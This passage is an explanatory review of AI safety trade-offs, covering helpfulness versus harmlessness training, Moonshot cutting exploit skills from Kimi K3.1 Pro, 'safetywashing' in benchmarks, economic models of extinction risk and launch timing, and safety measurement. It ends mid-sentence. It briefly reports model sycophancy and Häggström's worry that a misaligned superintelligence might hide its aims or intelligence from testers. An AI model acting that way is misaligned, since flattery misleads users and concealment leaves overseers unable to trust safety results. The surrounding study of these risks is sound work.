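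The natural remedy is to train models to be both helpful and harmless. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that the two goals often conflict, yet assistants trained on both were very helpful and much less harmful than those trained on helpfulness alone. Tanwar and Atanasova, however, report that reward models trained on both goals often did worse than those trained on only one. They found that nearly half of the neurons (small computing units) associated with each goal were associated with the other too. When they copied the activity of these shared neurons from each single-goal model into a model trained on both, the two sets of activity pushed it in opposite directions.

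In the paper's own results, however, safety training seems to reduce ordinary helpfulness only slightly. The mixed models averaged about 50% on the 17 helpfulness tests, one point below the helpfulness-only models. Much of the reported shortfall comes from comparing each mixed model with whichever specialist was right, a demanding standard because the specialists often disagree.

On trick questions where the worse answer looks more impressive, the harmlessness-only models beat the helpfulness-only models, by 74% to 23% in one set. Tanwar and Atanasova take this as a sign that harmlessness training protects against answers that only look helpful, which seems to support the usefulness argument. But the harmlessness-only models chose correctly only 18% of the time on an easy set of ordinary questions. A crude bias against impressive-looking answers would explain both results, and it would be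 undesirable in an assistant.

### What Kimi K3.1 Pro lost

A developer can also leave a dangerous skill out of a model instead of teaching the model when to refuse. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Refusals offer weak protection in such a model because anyone who downloads it can modify it, and Moonshot can't recall the copies.

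Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during training. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the training data and security exercises in the reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model was given the program, a short hint, and three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing.

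According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of these hacking tasks, while a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5%. With the cuts, the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model is still a capable hacker, since its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved only 33.3% of the tasks.

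The cuts probably prevented little harm, because a criminal who wants a free hacking tool can download a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count. Moonshot did avoid raising the best score among these open models by about five points, which is roughly what it said it was trying to do. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

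The loss of usefulness is harder to estimate. Defenders are the people most likely to miss the lost skill. A security team may need to write a working attack on its own software to convince a manager that a flaw is worth fixing. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect their software, especially old systems that get little attention. A model that is worse at exploiting flaws is probably somewhat worse at inspecting software too, but the hacking test can't measure how much worse, because every task in it is an attack.

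The cuts may not have made the model any less useful to programmers in general. The released version scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI coding agents, just behind the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But that doesn't show how it would have scored without the cuts. Moonshot has both versions, so it could measure any loss by giving them the same defensive work, such as finding flaws, patching them and reviewing old code. Attackers and defenders can both download V4.1-Flash, which limits both the protection the cuts provide and the harm they do to defenders.

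### Safety scores that track capability

Before-and-after comparisons like Moonshot's are rare. More often, a company releases a new model and reports that it scores higher than the old one on a safety benchmark. The new model is usually more capable too, and *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigates how much of the improvement in safety scores comes from greater capability alone.

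They first built a single measure of general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them on the same scale. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models, and each model's score on it served as its capability score.

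Next, they ranked the models by capability and again by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to score worse on the safety benchmark. For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

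| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids unethical conduct in text games | −49.9% |
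| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |

Scores on the top four benchmarks correlate with general capability at least as strongly as capability benchmarks correlate with each other. A company could therefore train a bigger model and advertise the higher scores as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and it can happen without any intent to deceive. They point out that Google DeepMind reported results on part of a bias benchmark as a safety measure, although that part mostly measures capability and the benchmark's makers had included it only as a comparison.

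These findings weaken the case for funding safety work on the grounds that safer models are more useful. Where safety rises with capability, safer models are more useful, but companies will supply that safety without separate work because customers want capable models. Other kinds of safety need deliberate effort, and the prospect of a more useful product may not persuade companies to fund it, particularly when the harm falls on people who aren't customers. InstructGPT is largely an example of the first kind, because its main measure of success was which answers people preferred, which is close to what MT-Bench measures.

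Sycophancy is the clearest example of the second. Preference training may contribute to it, since people like to hear that they are right, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Ren and colleagues found almost the same correlation in base models, which haven't been trained as chat assistants. The negative correlation describes models from 2024 or earlier, and a developer who set out to reduce sycophancy could change it.

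### Objections and later tests

A safety property can matter even if it correlates highly with general capability. A model that gives fewer false answers about medicines is safer even if it improved only because it knows more. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems cause fewer random accidents, but they object to taking credit for the improvement, because a high score doesn't show that anyone did anything special to achieve it.

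A correlation across models doesn't show what changed within any one of them. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, and the models had the same architecture, so size alone can't explain the gain. Ren and colleagues make a similar point about the Brier score, which combines a model's accuracy with how well its confidence matches its accuracy. The score can fairly compare training methods on a single model, but across language models it has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy.

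The choice of models may also have inflated the results. The sample ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to some of the best open models of early 2024. In such a varied group, the larger models will do better on almost any test that requires understanding a question. The same benchmarks might track capability less closely among today's frontier models, which are much more similar in ability.

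Some of the benchmarks were also easy to criticize. QuALITY is a reading test that researchers use in experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check. Its strong correlation with capability is unsurprising and doesn't show that the oversight methods are useless.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models and found that three factors explained most of the differences between the models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. If safety scores measured only capability, one factor should have been enough. Truthfulness could still be mostly capability, as the TruthfulQA result suggests, so the study qualifies the 2024 finding but does not overturn it.

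In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) measured models' tendencies separately from their capabilities. More capability normally helps with a task, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak. They therefore gave each task an ideal range for the strength of a tendency. The chance of success is highest in the middle of that range and falls to about half at either edge. They tested this on four tendencies, including risk aversion and readiness to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. Tendencies and capabilities together predicted the models' behaviour better than either did alone.

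Only some of those tendencies have much to do with safety, and the researchers deliberately pushed the models towards the extremes. Still, the ideal band describes what developers want from refusals well. A model should refuse often enough to turn away the fraudster, but not so often that it won't explain how to kill a frozen program. Greater capability might help a model tell the two requests apart, but the developer still has to decide where the limits should be.

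## How much delay and money safety is worth

Making AI safer can mean giving up money and time as well as capability. How much money or time is worth giving up depends on the possible harm, the most extreme being human extinction. Economists and philosophers have tried to write this trade-off as equations. The equations can't be used to calculate how likely extinction is, but they show which assumptions would lead someone to risk it.

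### Growth bought with a risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. Society chooses how many years to run it, and the choice involves four quantities:

- *g* is the rate at which consumption grows while the AI runs. Jones sets it at 10% a year, against about 2% in American history.
- *δ* is the chance, in each year of use, that the AI ends humanity.
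- *c* is consumption, the value of what an average person uses in a year.
- *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, as a multiple of yearly consumption.

Society does best to keep the AI running as long as

*δ* × *v*(*c*) < *g*

and to stop when the two sides are equal. The left side is the average loss from running it for another year, and the right side is the gain, both as shares of consumption. A year of American life is worth roughly $250,000 by the usual estimates, and yearly consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. If the yearly risk is 1%, the loss is 6% and the gain is 10%, so the AI is worth running. If the yearly risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and society should shut the AI down at once. Jones describes both risks as "completely made up", and a small change from one invented number to the other reverses the decision.

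Even at the lower risk, society should stop eventually, because as people get richer they have more to lose by dying and extra money adds less to their lives. How soon depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra money loses its value. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich when γ is 1, a quarter as much when γ is 2, and an eighth as much when γ is 3.

With a yearly extinction risk of 1% and a γ of 1, the best policy is to run the AI for 40 years. Consumption grows 55-fold over that time, and the total risk of extinction is one in three. With a γ of 2, society should stop running the AI after four and a half years, when consumption is up by 57% and the total risk is 4%.

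Jones also considers an AI that poses its whole risk at the moment people adopt it. Let *U*₀ be total welfare without the AI and *U*₁ total welfare if society adopts it and survives. The highest risk worth taking is then

*p*\* = 1 − *U*₀/*U*₁.

The table gives this highest risk under different assumptions. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. "Mortality halved" means the AI cuts the death rate to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

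| Value of γ | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, mortality halved | Unlimited consumption, same mortality | Unlimited consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the first column, the acceptable risk falls from 35% to about 2% as extra money comes to matter less to people who are already rich. Making the AI even more productive barely raises the acceptable risk. When γ is 2, ordinary growth already provides about 93% of the welfare that unlimited consumption would, so even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7%. Economists often assume a γ above 1, and Jones finds a γ of 1 or less unappealing because it implies that infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

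Lower mortality changes the answer much more. When γ is 3, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 1.9% to 26.5%. In this model, an extra year of life doesn't lose its value the way an extra dollar does, so a gain in life expectancy can directly offset a risk of death. The case for taking a large risk therefore depends almost entirely on medical gains. It also assumes that those gains and the danger come from the same AI. A model that reads chest scans could save lives without any risk of extinction, so the benefits of such tools don't justify building a more dangerous AI.

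People will also disagree about the gamble because they differ in wealth. Jones points out that someone very poor gains more from extra consumption than someone rich, and so should accept a higher risk. Most of the people who build frontier models are rich.

### Paying to lower the risk

That model leaves out the possibility of making the AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, assumes that AI is coming anyway and asks what it would be worth to reduce the danger. The basic sum is short:

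$10 million × 1% = $100,000 per person.

The $10 million is roughly what American government agencies use as the value of a life when they assess safety rules. Economists derive such figures from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

The result is more than a year's economic output per person, which is about $85,000 in the United States. Spread over twenty years, it is between 5% and 6% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when people cut back their economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones admits there is little sense that this was the right amount. The calculation for AI includes only people alive now, so accepting it doesn't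 require caring about future generations.

But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and spending might not do that. The model's baseline case assumes that spending could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. It also assumes that the risk is 1% and that society has ten years to prepare. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year.

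Nobody knows how large the extinction risk is or how much spending would reduce it, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, and the share that spending could remove ranged from none to all of it. Spending a year's GDP eliminated between 0% and 99% of that removable risk. In 65.1% of the runs, it was best to spend at least 1% of GDP a year, which would be nearly $300 billion in the United States. In 33.1%, it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. Jones chose the ranges, so a majority of runs favoring the spending doesn't mean that it would probably be worthwhile.

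The baseline numbers also don't seem to fit together. After allowing for age and discounting, Jones values the lives at stake at about 120 years of consumption per person. At most half of the 1% risk can be removed, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that, or a quarter of a percentage point. This reduction is worth 0.0025 × 120, or 0.3 years of GDP, so society would spend more than three times what it gained. Yet the recommended 15.8% a year adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP over the decade. The likely cause is that the equation measures spending in ten-year periods and the value of life in single years. If both are measured in years, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero.

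Very large budgets are justified again if the danger is greater. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, with everything else unchanged and both quantities in years, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. Spending could also work better than the baseline assumes, especially at first, since a young field can start with its easiest problems. The argument for very large budgets starts from the value of a life, which is its least doubtful part, but it also needs either a risk of several per cent or good evidence that the money would work.

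### Launch now or never

Safety also takes time, and people die while they wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence if it might either kill them or cure ageing. He thinks developing AI is like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which critics of AI development often use.

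The simplest version offers two options: launch superintelligence immediately, or never. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If *p* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever

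(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any *p* below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader took this to mean that a 97% risk was acceptable, and Bostrom replied that saying so could be highly misleading. The calculation shows only that average remaining life rises. It ignores who gets the extra years, and it treats 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as good as 40. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, although the average result is the same as what they have now. Bostrom's warning is right, but the reader's mistake was understandable because the paper's table of these cutoffs is headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

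The 97% cutoff is also sensitive to the paper's assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff would be 33%. If people care less about years further in the future, so that each year counts for 3% less than the one before, the paper's formulas give a cutoff of 44%. Bostrom treats that 3% rate as medium.

### Waiting while safety improves

In practice, society could launch later, after more safety work. Let *p*₀ be the risk of launching today and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, so that the risk after *t* years is *p*(*t*) = *p*₀e^(−*rt*). Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). Life expectancy is then

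*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*(*t*))/*m*₁.

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the time they can expect afterwards, which depends on their living long enough to see the launch and then surviving it. Life expectancy is highest when the launch comes after

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

years, or immediately if this number is negative.

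The formula compares the risk removed by waiting with the benefit lost to deaths in the meantime. Each year, 2.5% of people die before they can benefit. If the risk of launching is 20% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, a year's wait removes two percentage points of risk. It also loses 2.5% of an 80% chance of success, which is also two points. Waiting therefore gains almost nothing, and the best delay is eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of waiting removes five points of risk and loses only 1.25 points of benefit, so it is worth waiting much longer.

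| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years in the top right corner, but its formula gives 31.4, as a forum commenter noticed.)

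Long delays are best only when the danger is high and safety work is fairly slow. Fast work is finished before a long delay is needed, and if the work is very slow, people die during the delay while safety barely improves.

The delays look modest because the model's best launch time still leaves a lot of risk. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%, whatever the starting risk. If the cut is only 1% a year, the best time is when the risk has fallen to 69%. In a later reply to Bostrom, the commenter who found the misprint gives the example of a 50% starting risk and a 5% yearly cut. The launch then comes with a 32% risk remaining, although waiting a few more decades would bring it close to zero.

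Bostrom reruns the model with a 3% discount rate, a better quality of life after launch, and people who value each additional year of life slightly less than the one before. If the risk falls by 10% a year, it is still about 21% at launch in the more dangerous cases. Anyone who finds that appalling has to reject a more basic assumption than the discount rate.

The same commenter worries that the launch would never come, because a formula that gives a wait of three years today would give another three years next year. But if safety work succeeds, next year's starting risk would be lower, and the formula would give a wait of two years. The launch date would move back only if the risk didn't fall as expected, and then waiting longer might be right.

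### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom then divides the wait into two phases, the first before anyone can build the system and the second between its construction and its general release. In the first phase, researchers can study only weaker models and have to guess which of their methods will still work. In the second, they can examine the real system, run it in confinement and use it to speed up their own research. Bostrom therefore expects a "safety windfall" at the start of the second phase. In his model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first four months, then 25% a year for one year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that.

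Suppose the system is five years away, safety improves by 5% a year until then, and launching today would carry a 20% risk. The best pause after the system is built is then about nine months. If society could also shorten the five-year wait, the best strategy, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to build the system immediately and pause for 1.3 years before releasing it.

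The slogan depends on the windfall, whose size is an assumption, though some evidence supports its direction. OpenAI could measure the alignment tax on GPT-3 only after training the model. But GPT-3 could not deceive the people testing it. In his reply, *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström argues that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its aims or the extent of its intelligence. In that case, the results of safety work would be hardest to trust during the months when the work was supposed to go fastest.

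Somebody also has to be able to pause. Bostrom thinks the safest pause is one in which the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. But Bostrom estimates that any such lead is now only a few months, so a company that paused for 1.3 years would probably lose it. A longer pause would need governments to agree, and Bostrom lists many ways this could go wrong, such as secret development or a temporary ban that becomes permanent. Racing to build the system, as the first half of the slogan advises, is also likely to make competitors race, which could make a pause impossible. People who want development to stop altogether reject that half of the slogan too. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

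### People who don't exist yet

All these timing results are based on a person-affecting view of value, on which an outcome is good or bad only for the people who exist. On an impersonal view, the lives of people who might exist later also count. On that view, human extinction is much worse than the deaths of eight billion people, because it also prevents every life that would have followed.

Bostrom's earlier and very influential *Astronomical Waste* (2003) took the impersonal view and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. If humanity could one day settle other galaxies, every year of delay would forgo an enormous number of happy lives, but the future would be so long that a delay would hardly shorten it. If it lasted a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of it, the same expected loss as a one-point increase in the risk of extinction. Bostrom concluded that reducing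 the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The two papers differ in how much weight they give to the people who die waiting. In the 2026 model, their deaths are the main reason to hurry. In the 2003 argument, later people still receive the benefits, so a delay loses very little overall. Bostrom hasn't renounced the earlier view. In the forum discussion, he treats the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complicated ethics.

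Even a small concern for future people makes a much longer delay worthwhile. The commenter who rebuilt the model tested what happens if people are willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the delay grows from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch falls from about 19% to about 6%. Most people would probably accept that trade, even without caring about other galaxies.

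Counting future people doesn't always favour caution. Jones also gave more weight to the future in the case where AI brings unlimited consumption and γ is 2. The acceptable risk then falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, as one would expect from *Astronomical Waste*, but rises from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI halves mortality. The rise occurs partly because a lower death rate makes the population grow faster for ever. Even with a constant number of births each year, doubling lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50%.

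Jones and *Astronomical Waste* (2003) disagree here because they assume society has different options. Jones assumes that society decides once, and that if it refuses the AI, all later generations live shorter lives. In *Astronomical Waste*, society can wait and still get all the benefits later. A person who cares about future generations therefore needs to know whether a delay would postpone the benefits or lose them for good. Jones accepts that waiting may be best for as long as the risk can still be lowered.

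### Consent and other objections

Häggström's strongest objection is that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* never mentions consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, and here the patient is everyone. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom replied to a similar complaint on the forum that a patient who makes the final decision can still use an analysis of the options. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it leaves open who may act on it, and there is no sign that the majority Häggström asks for exists. Most Americans in the AP-NORC poll already thought AI was moving too fast, though they weren't asked about this gamble.

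Häggström guesses that most people, if asked, would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. No survey supports that guess, but it is plausible, and imposing the risk on people against their wishes, for their own good, would be paternalism on a very large scale.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, raised a related problem in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, and the paper suggests that the two might roughly cancel out. This may be true for living relatives, but not for unborn grandchildren or the wish that humanity should continue, because no comparable concern favours an earlier launch.

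It is unclear how strong that wish is. Another commenter, Oliver Habryka, pointed out that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years, and he expects that almost any politician would be horrified by a world in which everybody lived happily but nobody could have children. A third commenter took falling birth rates as a sign that people care little about posterity, and cited a study by the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which most people did not judge human extinction to be uniquely bad. But more participants did when the researchers asked them to think about the long-term consequences, which suggests that many people care about the future when reminded of it.

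The models treat a 20% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 20% of people, since each person's chance of dying is the same. A wish for humanity to continue would also make the first one worse. The commenter who rebuilt the model thinks that killing a fifth of humanity to lengthen the lives of the rest would be horrible, and that the gamble is even worse because it might leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom replies that killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing a risky technology is not. This is plausible, but it answers only the comparison to killing. Jones acknowledges that many people would not treat the two risks as equal, and that taking this seriously could lower the acceptable risk.

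The 97% calculation also assumes that everyone who survives gets the longer life. One forum commenter asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it. Average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. If one person in a hundred got the 1,400 years and everyone else kept their 40, the cutoff would fall from 97% to about 25%, and the other 99 would be risking their lives for no extra years. Bostrom does consider some differences between people, and argues that the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from an early launch. But they gain only if the treatments reach them, and the screening programme in India depended on a care network that many poor places don't have.

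Failure might also be worse than death. In the model, failure means zero further years of life, but another commenter fears that a small group could control a superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else permanently. If some failures leave people alive in conditions worse than death, the acceptable risk is lower than in any of these calculations.

If ordinary medicine could slow ageing, people would lose less by waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom tests an extreme case in which mortality falls to the level of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as the system exists but before its release. With a 50% risk at that point, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 in one typical scenario. The paper doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, but Bostrom agreed on the forum that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile. A government could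 fund that research whatever its view of AI risk.

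## What it takes to measure safety

Jones's calculations about when to run a risky AI use invented probabilities of extinction, so nobody can act on the answers. Claim B, that AI's safety depends on measuring its dangers scientifically, is partly a demand for better numbers. The Future of Life Institute's profile *Maike Osborne* gives an Oxford AI researcher's reason for wanting them, which is that people's ability to measure AI systems is falling behind their ability to build them.

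Researchers cannot measure the chance of extinction by running repeated trials. But AI also poses smaller dangers that recur often enough to count, and other fields have long experience measuring things that are hard to observe.

### Constructs, validity and calibration

Doctors can measure a patient's height directly, but they have to infer depression from something else, such as answers to a questionnaire. A property that has to be inferred is called a construct, and a chatbot's honesty and harmfulness are constructs too. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its makers say it measures. A test of honesty made up of hard factual questions may have low construct validity, because a model can fail it through ignorance rather than dishonesty.

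*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) pairs validity with reliability. A reliable test gives about the same result each time someone repeats it, but it isn't necessarily valid. For example, a tape measure gives very consistent readings of head size, and some Victorian scientists were wrong to treat those readings as a measure of intelligence.

Calibration ties the numbers on a scale to something known outside the test, as thermometer makers do with the freezing point of water. Only 38% of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. If a model's toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, we can't conclude that its users encounter half as much harm, because nobody has checked how either score relates to the harm they experience.

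Calibration can also go out of date. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a Google system that did well on 115,973 old mammograms (X-rays of the breast) from Britain's National Health Service. When the researchers ran it on new cases at 12 sites, the data differed from its earlier data, and the threshold for flagging a possible cancer needed resetting.

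### What a model can do, tends to do, and leads to

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes a system's capabilities from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of an AI that can find the best way to assign staff to tasks but still favours one sex when it hands out responsibilities. Unlike a capability test, which should get the system to do its best, a propensity test should show how it usually behaves.

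Measuring harm takes a further step, because harm depends on what people do with the output. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, point out that an answer can be accurate and still dangerous, for example by giving precise details that help someone injure themselves. They cite a review of more than 760 papers on language models in health care, which found that researchers had concentrated on accuracy and neglected safety and usefulness.

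To measure harm in use, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend comparing people who have ordinary tools such as web search, the AI working alone, and people who have the AI. Their main measure is the ratio

*U* = performance of people with the AI / performance of people without it.

If 10% of people can complete a task using web search and 50% can do it with the model, *U* is 5. *U* measures marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of existing tools. The ratio can mislead without the baseline success rate, since a rise from one success in a million attempts to five in a million also gives a *U* of 5. Experimenters can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they have to use harmless stand-in tasks, as a biology trial with novices did. Someone then has to show that success at the stand-in predicts success at the real task.

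### The mammography trial

Medicine has dealt with problems like these for decades and now applies its methods to AI. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could take over some of that work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to two groups. The control group had the usual two readings without AI. In the other group, an AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

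The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are found between screenings or within two years of the last one. This is a good measure of safety because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the AI's work. If screening misses a cancer that later causes symptoms, the woman's doctors will usually find it. The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would count as no worse if, after allowing for chance, its rate of interval cancers was at most 20% above that of the control group.

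| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but not statistically significantly so. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this big about 41% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Because 18% is below the trial's 20% limit, the trial met its standard for showing that AI-supported screening was no worse. It did not show that AI prevents interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography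 screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports the 12% as a reduction achieved by AI.

"No worse" was still a valuable result, because an earlier analysis had found that the AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Vaccaro and colleagues want safety researchers to use the same logic. An experiment that finds "no significant difference" may have been too small to detect one. To support a claim of safety, an experiment has to show that any difference lies within limits the researchers chose beforehand.

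The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant but is hard to interpret. Two random groups of almost equal size should have had about the same number of cancers, yet doctors found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Apart from any due to chance, the extra 65 must be either cancers that the AI helped to find early or cancers that would never have caused trouble. Finding harmless cancers raises the sensitivity figure without helping anybody. Harmless finds are probably not the whole explanation, because the improvement appeared in invasive cancers and not in the "in situ" kind, which is less likely to become dangerous. This ambiguity makes the interval cancers important, and it is a pity that the trial left the true difference between the groups uncertain.

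The trial also covered only one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with fairly experienced radiologists. It used version 1.7 of the AI, and its result strictly applies only to that version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, against 87.1% for version 1.7, but did no better on interval cancers. Language models change much faster than this, and most would be replaced before a two-year follow-up ended.

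### Benchmarks that disagree

Most AI safety benchmarks have no equivalent of the interval cancer, an event in the world that shows whether the test was right. Usually another language model reads the answers and decides which are unsafe. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much the results depend on that decision. They chose five popular benchmarks that should agree, because all take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, which is a judging model with its instructions and threshold. The researchers gave every set of prompts to 13 open models and had all five scorers judge the same answers, giving 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer.

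Five scorers differed sharply on the answers to prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions. The benchmark's own scorer rated 97% of the answers unsafe, because it flags almost anything that looks like an answer. The JailbreakBench scorer, which checks for specific harmful details, rated 12% unsafe. The other three rated between 29% and 45% unsafe.

Across the whole experiment, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points for scorers and 9.9 for prompts. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive because it covers only 13 models, and scorers had the larger effect in just eight of them.

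The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks across combinations, but one model adapted for finance moved by nine places. These benchmarks can therefore identify a model whose refusals someone has removed, but they are much less useful to a bank choosing between two ordinary models.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also checked construct validity. If two benchmarks both measure privacy harms, their privacy rankings of models should be more similar than one benchmark's rankings on privacy and, say, fraud. Only four of ten categories passed this check, three of them by less than 0.01. For fraud, the correlation between benchmarks was 0.84, against 0.81 between different harms on the same benchmark. For privacy, the figures were 0.29 and 0.69. The check is hard to pass with these models because three of them had lost their refusals and would tend to do badly on every kind of harm, making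 the categories look alike. But that should also have raised the correlation between benchmarks on privacy, which was still only 0.29.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for the properties behind benchmark scores with item response theory, which exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. It gives the chance that a model passes a test item as

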